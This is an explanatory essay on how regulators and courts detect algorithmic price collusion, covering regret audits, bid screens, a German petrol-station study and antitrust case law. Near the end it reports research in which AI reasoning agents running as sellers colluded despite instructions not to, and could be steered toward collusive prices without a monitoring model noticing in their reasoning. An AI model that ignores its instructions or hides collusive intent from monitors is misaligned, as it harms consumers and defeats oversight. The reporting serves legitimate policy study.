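A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit only with that of the best single price. Hartline and colleagues use an example to show why this is not enough. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1, buyers' valuations of each product are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and seller 2 always charges 0.66. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less, and it charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. By my calculation from these figures, it earns 0.178 per round, slightly more than the 0.177 it could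 earn with any single price, so its best-in-hindsight regret is not positive. But charging 0.60 instead of 0.66 would raise its profit to 0.191, so its calibrated regret is positive. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) proves that sellers without best-in-hindsight regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices in a standard two-seller market.

The auditor does not know what the seller would have sold at other prices. The seller must therefore record, for every round, the price it charged, the quantity it sold, and the probability with which its program would have chosen each possible price. If the program charges a certain price 5% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at that price as 20 sales, and counts zero for that price in all other rounds. Over many rounds, the average of these counts approaches the average quantity the seller would have sold at that price.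 The original method works only if the program sometimes tries every price, but a firm can usually add a few random prices to a good program at little cost. The auditor needs neither the source code nor the rivals' prices.

The method does need a great deal of data. Let k be the number of possible prices, p_max the highest of them, r the target level of regret, π the lowest probability with which the program tries any price, and α the acceptable chance of error. A sufficient number of rounds, with at most one unit sold in each, is

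T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)².

With two prices of at most 1, a target of 0.05, a 10% minimum probability and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives about 2 million rounds. With ten prices, a target of 0.01 and a 1% minimum probability, it gives about 170 billion. The formula covers the worst case, so fewer rounds may be enough in practice, but *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* says the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

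The auditor adds a margin of error to the estimated regret and passes the seller if the total is at most 2r. Given enough rounds and a 5% chance of error, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes at least 95% of the time. A seller whose regret is at least 2r at every permitted cost fails at least 95% of the time. Passing therefore means that the seller's prices were close to the best it could do at some cost the auditor considers possible, which Hartline and colleagues call plausible non-collusion. Failing does not prove collusion, because a seller that optimises badly also fails. They accept this because good pricing programs that can pass are widely available.

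### Untried prices and unknown costs

A shop may avoid some prices for innocent reasons, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 refinement lets such a shop pass if its regret would be low even under the least favourable assumption about the prices it avoids. Demand cannot rise with price, so the auditor assumes the shop would have sold as much at 3.00 as at the nearest lower price it does use. If the shop has never tried a lower price, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought.

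This puts the burden of proof on the seller. A seller that is competing but has charged a single price for years will often fail the audit, because its record can't rule out that a price cut would have been more profitable. The refined audit resolves doubts about demand against the seller and doubts about cost in its favour.

A seller charging supracompetitive prices can pass the audit if the auditor is unsure of its costs. In the refinement's test, two Q-learners with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 played a million rounds. They usually settled at prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the most profitable equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, twice the example threshold of 0.006, but only about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. An auditor who considered a cost of 0.3 possible would therefore pass it. The remedy is to investigate what costs are reasonable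 in the industry, or to require software vendors to log the costs that their customers enter.

The audit also evaluates what a program did, not what it would have done. A seller who tosses a coin to choose between a collusive program and a competitive one will pass the audit if the competitive one comes up. The paper defends this result on the ground that nobody could detect the collusive program from data it never produced.

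Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals*, raise a different objection, that bidders can coordinate profitably while each one's bids, taken alone, look just like a competitor's. Honest bidders whose bids vary for reasons an auditor cannot explain already have some regret. An auditor who sets the regret threshold high enough to pass them may also pass the coordinating bidders. This depends on the unexplained variation being a departure from optimal bidding, which Xu and colleagues consider plausible but have not proved.

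### Does the rival's reaction count?

Calibrated regret holds the rival's prices fixed. The auditor assumes that if a seller had charged Low instead of High, its rival would still have charged High. Grim sellers keep charging High because this assumption is false. The table shows what happens over 100 rounds of the two-price market if one seller switches to the other price in every round.

| Both sellers use | Actual profit per round | Profit after switching, rival's prices fixed | Profit after switching, rival reacts | Regret audit | P₂ |
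|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 3 | 5 | 1.04 | Fail | True |
| Always High | 3 | 5 | 5 | Fail | False |
| Always Low | 1 | 0 | 0 | Pass | False |

A grim seller regrets not having earned 5 if we ignore the reaction, but regrets nothing if we count it, since it would have earned 5 once and 1 in each of the other 99 rounds. Computer scientists call the second measure policy regret. Hartline and colleagues advise against using it to define competition, because a seller can have no policy regret and still charge prices that are not best responses within each round. Similarly, Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, does not count high prices as competitive if they are an equilibrium of the repeated game but not of a single round.

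The audit therefore establishes whether a seller could have earned more in each round, while a knowledge test concerns what the seller could work out about its rival's response. The table suggests a way to combine them, by comparing the profit from switching before and after counting the rival's reaction. For grim sellers, this profit drops from 5 to 1.04, and the drop measures how strongly the threat protects the price. For always-High sellers, there is no drop. But an auditor who had only a record of steady High prices could not fill in the column that counts the reaction.

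Sellers using grim-trigger strategies also could not produce the record that the original audit requires, because their first random Low price would start a permanent price war. Only sellers that forgive a Low price could keep colluding while trying every price.

An auditor who may query the programs without affecting the market can learn more. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, draw an arrow from every pair of last period's prices to the pair that the two programs would charge next. In a simple competitive case, every arrow leads straight to the competitive prices. In a collusive case, most paths pass through a punishment before returning to the high price. They tested this on 1,800 pairs of trained Q-learners. Three measures of the graph's shape, including how many paths run through a single pair of prices, correlated with profit at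 between 0.57 and 0.67 in absolute value. The auditor doesn't need to know costs, demand, or even which prices are high.

This method misses collusion sustained by grim strategies. In the two-price market, the arrow from HH leads back to HH, while the arrows from HL, LH and LL all lead to LL. Eschenbaum and Meylahn measure only the largest connected part of the graph, which here is the part around LL. Two grim sellers are therefore classified as competitive even if they always charge High. In their own market with three prices, they classify 28 equilibria as competitive, but 27 of these contain a higher price sustained by a grim threat.

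*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) proposes a test that needs only the two sellers' prices. The auditor simulates Q-learners whose settings are in equilibrium and others whose settings are collusive, then checks which simulated prices the real ones resemble. This could work if the sellers are known to use Q-learning in a market the auditor can simulate, but an auditor who has only prices would rarely know that.

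### Bids that no competitor should make

In a procurement auction, firms bid to supply a project and the lowest bid wins. *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions* (Chassang, Kawai and colleagues, 2021) studied about 7,100 municipal and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. It found surprisingly few losing bids just above the winning one. This is suspicious because a winner with no close rivals could have bid higher and still won.

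Suppose a firm bids 95 in each of 200 auctions and wins 100 of them. If it had bid 96, it would have earned 1 more on every project it still won. If it would still have won at least 99, the higher bid would have been more profitable at any cost, even zero:

99 × (96 − c) − 100 × (95 − c) = 4 + c > 0.

The firm may have had private information about each project or about its rivals, but this does not explain the bid of 95. Adding 1 to every bid requires no information, so a well-informed firm could have done at least as well as it would have by doing that. Given enough auctions to rule out bad luck, competition cannot explain the bids, so the screen is robust to whatever the firms knew.

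Lower bids can be informative too. Many losing bids were only slightly too high, so a 2% cut would have multiplied a firm's chance of winning by about 4.5 in the municipal auctions and 4.1 in the national ones. On those averages, the cut would have been profitable for any firm whose cost was below about 97% of its bid. Some firms may have had thinner margins than that, but a firm with a thin margin has more to gain from raising its bid, so Chassang and colleagues combine the two kinds of deviation.

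The screen assumes that winning today does not affect a firm's future costs. A builder with too few workers for two projects might rationally bid high on the second, and so fail the test without colluding. Chassang and colleagues accept that failure does not prove collusion, but failures occur where we would expect collusion. High bids fail more often than low ones. Japan's Fair Trade Commission investigated four groups of firms in the national data, and in three of them the gap around the winning bid disappeared once the investigation began. The fourth group initially denied the charges and seems to have continued colluding for some time.

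Firms that pass a test may still be colluding. Kawai and Nakabayashi compared firms targeted by an intervention with a control group. The targeted firms' bids began to pass a test for bid-rigging, but the evidence suggested that the firms were hiding their collusion rather than ending it.

Other screens hold costs roughly constant. Firms that take turns winning may be colluding, or each may bid low only when it has spare capacity. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) looks only at auctions in which the winning and losing bids were very close. Competitors with nearly equal bids should have similar costs, so if the narrow winner is regularly the firm whose turn it is, differences in costs are unlikely to explain it.

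*Collusion in Auctions with Constrained Bids* (Chassang and Ortner, 2019) comes closest to testing for threats from records alone. A minimum price limits how severely firms can punish one another. In the two-price market, suppose a minimum price raises each seller's profit during a price war from 1 to 2 and leaves the other profits unchanged. Grim sellers then need a δ of at least 2/3 instead of 1/2, so two sellers with a δ of 0.6 can no longer keep the price High. A minimum price should therefore lower some winning bids if firms are colluding, which would be strange if they were competing. Chassang and Ortner found this effect in Japanese procurement data without having to observe a punishment.

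### Prices that move together

Another way to look for coordination is to measure how much one seller's price reveals about another's. Mutual information does this for any kind of relationship, not just a linear one:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))].

The sum covers all pairs of prices, and p gives how often each price or pair occurs. The result is zero if the prices are independent.

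Mutual information between prices can give exactly the wrong answer as a test for collusion. Suppose two sellers face the same cost, which is high or low with equal probability in each period, and each independently bases its price on that cost. They always charge the same price, so either price reveals the other completely, and mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum with two possible prices. For two grim sellers, whose prices never vary, it is 0, as synergy was.

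An investigator can correct for costs by measuring the information the two sellers' prices still share once costs are known. For the sellers that follow the cost, this is 0 bits. But if the investigator's cost data are wrong in a tenth of periods, 0.47 bits remain, even though neither seller responds to the other. Measures that use the order of events, such as Granger causality and its information-theoretic counterpart, transfer entropy, have the same weakness. If seller 2 learns the cost one period later than seller 1, seller 1's price perfectly predicts seller 2's next price, so seller 2 appears to be following seller 1.

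Xu and colleagues used correlation to measure such dependence in a real market. They collected 77,684 bids from 24 days of auctions on the Ethereum blockchain, in which 39 bidders competed for the right to assemble the next block of transactions. After they removed the effect of public information, the bids of many pairs still moved closely together. Some of these pairs were a single operator bidding under several names, which is legal. Even with the pairs they could identify as single operators excluded, a screen would need a threshold between 0.50 and 0.81 to flag only 5% of the rest, 20 to 32 times what chance alone would require. More data would not lower this threshold, because the dependence is real. Xu and colleagues treat the remaining pairs as honest, but some of them could be colluding.

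They also had language models bid in simulated auctions. When they corrected for only two of the six facts that all bidders saw, the correlation between bids was 0.023 for different models and 0.110 for two copies of one model. When they corrected for all six facts with a more flexible method, the correlations fell to 0.0001 and 0.053. Shared information therefore explained nearly all of the correlation between different models and about half of that between copies. The remaining correlation between copies suggests that they have similar habits.

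Xu and colleagues conclude that regulators should count independent decision-makers instead of trying to detect coordination from bids. Grouping 40 bidding names into 23 operators raised a standard index of market concentration from 0.066 to 0.228.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The best-known field study of pricing algorithms concerns German petrol stations. Since 2013, stations have had to report every price change to the authorities in real time, and consumers can see the prices in apps. The government introduced the rule partly because it worried about tacit collusion. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) used these data for 2016 to 2018. AI pricing software became widely available in 2017.

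They did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they looked for sudden shifts in how often a station changed its price in a day, the average size of those changes, and how quickly it responded to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted abruptly within four weeks. About 30% of stations met this condition, most of them in mid-2017.

Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, since a brand's decision to support the software should not depend on conditions at any one station.

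| Stations compared in the 2021 working paper | Change in average margin |
|---|---|
| All adopters | +0.8 cents per litre (about 9%) |
| Adopters with no competitor in their postcode | No significant change |
| Adopters with competitors in their postcode | +0.9 cents per litre |
| Two-station markets, one adopts | No change |
| Two-station markets, both adopt | +3.2 cents per litre (about 38%) |

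The published version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three adopted algorithmic pricing.

If the software had raised margins simply by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too. The results suggest instead that the software changed how stations competed.

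In markets with two stations, margins began to rise only about a year after both had adopted the programs, which suggests that this change took a while to develop. Around the same time, stations became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs had learned that undercutting would not be profitable.

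The asymmetry is better evidence than the response to cuts alone. In the numerical example, a short-sighted firm follows a quarter of any change in its rival's price, up or down. A station that becomes quicker to follow cuts but not rises doesn't behave this way. It could be punishing its rival or matching lower prices, as Shell had promised to do from 2015. That promise came too early to explain the change by itself, but new software might have made price matching faster. Either way, a version of P₂ that required an immediate response would probably be true of such a station.

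Assad and colleagues used response speed to identify adopters, so some increase in quick responses is built into their method, although this does not explain why the increase came a year later. They did not see the programs, so they cannot tell whether the programs learned to avoid undercutting or managers adjusted the settings after a year of experience. The public data do not include the quantities sold or the probabilities of other prices, so nobody could use them to run the regret audit. The knowledge test would be even harder to run, because a station may match every cut without any information about its rival's strategy, and its rival may have learned only that cuts lose money.

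More recent field evidence comes mainly from markets where competitors share software. One example is Eschenbaum's 2026 study of Australian batteries. Another 2026 study, by Calder-Wang and Kim and cited by Eschenbaum and Meylahn, links shared pricing software to higher rents in American apartment buildings during economic recoveries. The software may have coordinated rents, or it may have detected rising demand sooner than a human manager would.

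## What courts accept as proof of an agreement

If a German petrol station responds to every price cut and its rival has learned not to cut prices, drivers may pay more without either station breaking the law. Competition law in the United States and the European Union forbids sellers to coordinate their prices but allows them to watch one another and respond. Judges therefore had to decide which kinds of mutual understanding are illegal, and how they can be proved, long before sellers used software.

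### Conscious commitment

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, forbids a "contract, combination . . . or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), a herbicide maker had dropped a discount distributor after other distributors complained about its prices. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the complaints alone did not prove a conspiracy, because distributors complain about price-cutters even when there is no conspiracy. The Court required evidence that tends to exclude the possibility that the companies acted independently and to prove "a conscious commitment to a common scheme".

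In Monsanto, the Court required more than knowledge of the other party's strategy to prove an agreement. A manufacturer may announce resale prices and refuse to supply anyone who charges less, and a distributor may go along to avoid losing its supply. That distributor knows the manufacturer's strategy, including the punishment, and complies because of it, but the two have not made an agreement. According to a footnote in the opinion, an agreement also requires that the manufacturer sought the distributor's acquiescence and that the distributor communicated it. Monsanto lost because the jury had heard evidence of this kind. The company had threatened price-cutters with short supplies of a new herbicide, and one distributor that refused at first later told Monsanto it would charge the suggested price.

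The Court applies a similar distinction to competitors. *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (Souter, 2007) concerned regional telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's territories. The central question, which the Court took from the 1954 case *Theatre Enterprises*, was whether the parallel conduct came from independent decisions or from "an agreement, tacit or express". If firms in a concentrated market recognise that their profits depend on one another's prices and act accordingly, that is "not in itself unlawful". Economists call this behaviour tacit *collusion*, which is easily confused with a tacit *agreement*, but only the agreement is illegal.

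*In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (Posner, 2015) concerned four mobile carriers that had raised the price of single text messages while their costs were falling. The plaintiffs had found an email in which a T-Mobile executive called the latest increase "colusive", but Posner replied that the email fitted tacit collusion at least as well as an agreement. He noted that a firm might follow a rival's price rise for several reasons, including the fear that the rival will otherwise bring its price back down and the firm will lose the sales it gained by charging less. A seller that reasons this way is acting on a prediction of its rival's response, which is what the knowledge test is meant to detect. In Posner's view, the seller has done nothing illegal if it has not communicated with the rival.

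### Excluding independent action

In one respect, these standards of proof are easier to meet than the logic's standard for knowledge. The observer in the market with hidden costs knew that the sellers were colluding only if the record ruled out every other history, however unlikely. An American plaintiff needs evidence that *tends* to exclude independent action, so a judge can disregard a far-fetched alternative.

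But the plaintiff also has to rule out independent action, and American courts count two sellers adopting grim separately as independent. An observer who learned that costs were low and that P₁ and P₂ were both true could rule out competition, but not separate adoption.

Plaintiffs also tend to get evidence about strategies late. They usually cannot inspect a defendant's program until discovery, when each side must hand over documents and data. Under *Twombly*, they reach discovery only if their complaint already contains facts that plausibly suggest an agreement. Souter defended this rule partly by citing the high cost of discovery in antitrust cases. A customer who suspects that two pricing programs punish each other's price cuts therefore needs some other sign of an agreement before a court will let anyone test the programs.

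### A notice to travel agents

European law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Dyestuffs* (1972), the EU's Court of Justice defined these as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation, without reaching an agreement. In *Woodpulp II* (1993), it held that parallel prices prove a concerted practice only if nothing else plausibly explains them. Firms may adapt to their rivals' actual or expected conduct, but they may not contact each other, directly or indirectly, in ways that influence a rival's conduct or reveal their own plans, where this distorts normal competition.

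The Court's 2016 judgment in *Eturas*, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, depended on what Lithuanian travel agencies knew about a change to their shared online booking system. At 12:20 on 27 August 2009, the system's administrator sent a notice through its internal mail announcing that, from 2 p.m., the system would automatically reduce any discount above 3% to 3%. The administrator wrote that this would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only by taking extra technical steps.

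Lithuania's Competition Council held 30 agencies liable, reasoning that any agency that did not object could assume the others would limit their discounts too. Some agencies replied that they had never read the notice, and investigators could establish only that it had been sent to at least two agencies.

The Court treated awareness and participation as separate matters:

1. Sending the notice does not prove that an agency knew what it said, because firms are presumed innocent. Other "objective and consistent" evidence may justify presuming that it knew, but the agency must be able to rebut this, for example by showing that it never opened the notice.
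2. An agency that did know may be presumed to have taken part, unless it publicly distanced itself, reported the practice or has other evidence, such as a record of regularly giving discounts above 3%.

Lawrance and Linsner (2017), in *Eturas*, describe how the Lithuanian court then sorted the agencies.

| What the evidence showed | Took part in a concerted practice |
|---|---|
| The agency knew of the cap and did not oppose it | Yes |
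| The agency knew of the cap and opposed it | No |
| Not enough evidence that the agency knew | No |

Agencies in the first and last rows could have charged identical prices, since the software capped both. They differed only in what they knew, which no one could have determined from their prices. But the second row shows that an agency could know of the scheme without joining it. An agency that read the notice and objected knew as much about its rivals' likely discounts as one that read it and did nothing. The Court was willing to treat silence as assent, as it does when a firm attends a cartel meeting without protesting.

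The agencies did not need common knowledge of the cap. An agency that read the notice could not tell who else had received it, so the Court accepted that an objection to the administrator could be enough. The agency could still predict its rivals' discounts, because the cap applied automatically to anyone who did not work around it.

*Eturas* would be hard to extend to two sellers that play grim-trigger strategies and have only seen each other's prices, because the travel agencies in that case knew about a message. A seller that infers from past price wars that its rival will retaliate may know more about that rival than the agencies knew about theirs, but nobody has sent it a proposal to accept or reject. The judgment also does not settle what happens if a pricing agent opens such a message and no employee sees it. A court would first have to decide whether the firm knew about the message.

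### Hotels and landlords

Sellers that share pricing software may never contact one another, but they all deal with the same vendor. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the vendor (the hub) connects rivals (the spokes) that have also agreed among themselves. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests of Las Vegas Strip hotels alleged such a conspiracy but dropped the claim on appeal, according to Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing First Appellate Decision Settlement and New Legislation Part 2*. They argued instead that the hotels' separate software licences, taken together, had inflated room prices. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the dismissal of the case in August 2025. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al*.

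American enforcement agencies had argued for a broader rule. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) summarises their position that an invitation to act together, followed by conduct that shows acceptance, can be illegal even if the competitors never agree directly. Signing up with the same vendor could count as acceptance. This resembles *Eturas*, except that the travel agents there only had to stay silent rather than sign a contract.

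A second appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached a different result on July 29, 2026. It reinstated the complaint in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment*, in which guests accused Atlantic City casino-hotels of fixing prices through software from the same vendor. Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* describes the decision as the first appellate ruling on how to plead a hub-and-spoke conspiracy of this kind. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the Third Circuit reversed because, unlike the lower court, it read the complaint as alleging that the software processes each hotel's private data along with its competitors'.

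The two appeals courts may be less divided than A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* suggests, because the Las Vegas guests had given up the claim on which the Atlantic City guests succeeded. The Third Circuit also decided only that the Atlantic City guests' allegations were plausible, so the guests still have to prove them.

In the logic, pooled data correspond to D_G with every hotel in G. An investigator with a copy of the software could test for pooling by changing only one hotel's private bookings and checking whether another hotel's recommended price changes. The hotels' own part in the pooling would still need proof, such as evidence that each knew its rivals' data were used to set its own prices.

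Private data were also central to the litigation over RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued the company in 2024. In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents, and to train its models on private data only if they are at least a year old. Keppo and colleagues ran an experiment in which prices fell when one seller could not see the other's past prices, and they cite it as support for the theory behind the case. The support is limited, because rivals in many markets can see past prices anyway, while RealPage's landlords were supplying data that their rivals could not otherwise have obtained.

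Two states changed their laws in 2025. California now prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing anyone into adopting the price it recommends. Plaintiffs under the state's antitrust law also no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action, which removes one of the obstacles described above. New York's statute, which covers only residential rents, applies to landlords who, knowingly or with reckless disregard, set rents using software that coordinates information from several landlords. "Reckless disregard" could cover a landlord who deliberately avoided learning how the software worked. Lawrance and Linsner warn European firms that deliberate ignorance may not protect them either.

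All these cases and statutes concern software or data that competitors share. None of the cases involves separate agents that began keeping prices high on their own, although Keppo and colleagues quote a senior Justice Department official's warning about "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement".

### What evidence about strategies could add

If investigators establish that two sellers' programs satisfy P₁ and P₂ and are best responses to each other, an economist would call this tacit collusion. In an American court, however, the finding might help the defendants. It shows that each program did what was best for its owner given the other program, which explains the high price without an agreement. The trial judge in *Twombly* reasoned similarly when he dismissed the complaint because nothing in it suggested that staying out of other territories was against the companies'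 own interests.

Two always-High sellers could be in more legal trouble. Each gives up a profit of 5 in every period even though its rival would not react if it took that profit. This is hard to explain unless the sellers have promised each other something or their programs are bad at pricing. A failed regret audit has the same two explanations. So the sellers that deter each other most effectively may have the better defence.

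A finding about strategies would be more useful where investigators already have evidence of contact. A concerted practice has three elements: the firms concert with one another, they act on the market afterwards, and the first causes the second. European courts presume the causal link if a firm stays in the market after exchanging information with competitors, but the firm may rebut the presumption. Either side could test the link directly with a copy of the pricing agent. Suppose the agent's memory contains a rival's message proposing a High price. If the agent charges High with the message and Low without it, the message changed the price. If it charges High in both cases, the firm has some evidence that the agent would have charged High anyway. In a similar experiment, Fish and colleagues replaced their sellers' notes, and the prices changed.

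A test of whether firms know each other's strategies still would not replace evidence that they communicated. The firms in Harrington's model know only that rivals will match a price rise. If they learned this by watching prices, they have probably only adapted to one another, but if their managers told one another, they may have broken the law in both the United States and Europe, even though their strategies are the same.

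### Prohibiting algorithms or certifying agents

Harrington proposes prohibiting certain pricing algorithms whether or not their owners have communicated. A court would then examine how a program responds to its rivals, and P₂ or something like it could be part of the offence itself.

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes that AI agents that reason in writing should need a certificate, based on their behaviour in representative situations, before they can make market decisions. In its experiments, sellers running DeepSeek-R1 tended to collude even when their instructions told them not to. The researchers could also steer the sellers towards extremely collusive or highly competitive prices without another language model detecting the difference in their written reasoning. A firm could therefore profit from collusion even though its instructions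 and its agent's reasoning both look innocent. The paper concludes that regulators should presume that firms using such agents intend to collude, and that firms should have to prove otherwise.

That assumption seems too broad. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini sellers did respond to an explicit instruction to avoid collusion. The assumption would also fit poorly with *Eturas*, where the Court refused to presume even that a firm had read a message sent to it. But certification does not depend on the assumption, because a regulator can require a safety test before a product goes on sale without accusing the manufacturer of wrongdoing.

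Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews consider whether a deal would give competing sellers the same pricing objectives, a step that also requires no proof of agreement. They argue that high prices harm consumers whatever reasoning produces them, and that researchers cannot yet identify that reasoning.

Posner gives the main argument for leaving independent adaptation lawful, in reply to Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor who would make tacit collusion illegal. If a seller in a concentrated market may not charge the most profitable price, it might have to prove that its price only covers its costs, and antitrust law would then resemble the price regulation once applied to public utilities. A ban would also make a tacit colluder of any new competitor that charged the going price, so it could discourage firms from entering concentrated markets, where new competitors are most needed.

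The certification paper answers that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because it is hard for people to sustain and hard to prove, and that AI agents remove the first difficulty. This may be true, but it does not tell a seller what price to charge instead. Harrington's approach comes closer, because it restricts how a program responds to rivals but lets the seller choose its price. But competing firms also cut their prices after a rival does. To tell when a response is too large, a regulator would still need the estimates of costs and demand that Posner wanted to keep out of court, though it would use them to judge the response rather than to set a price.
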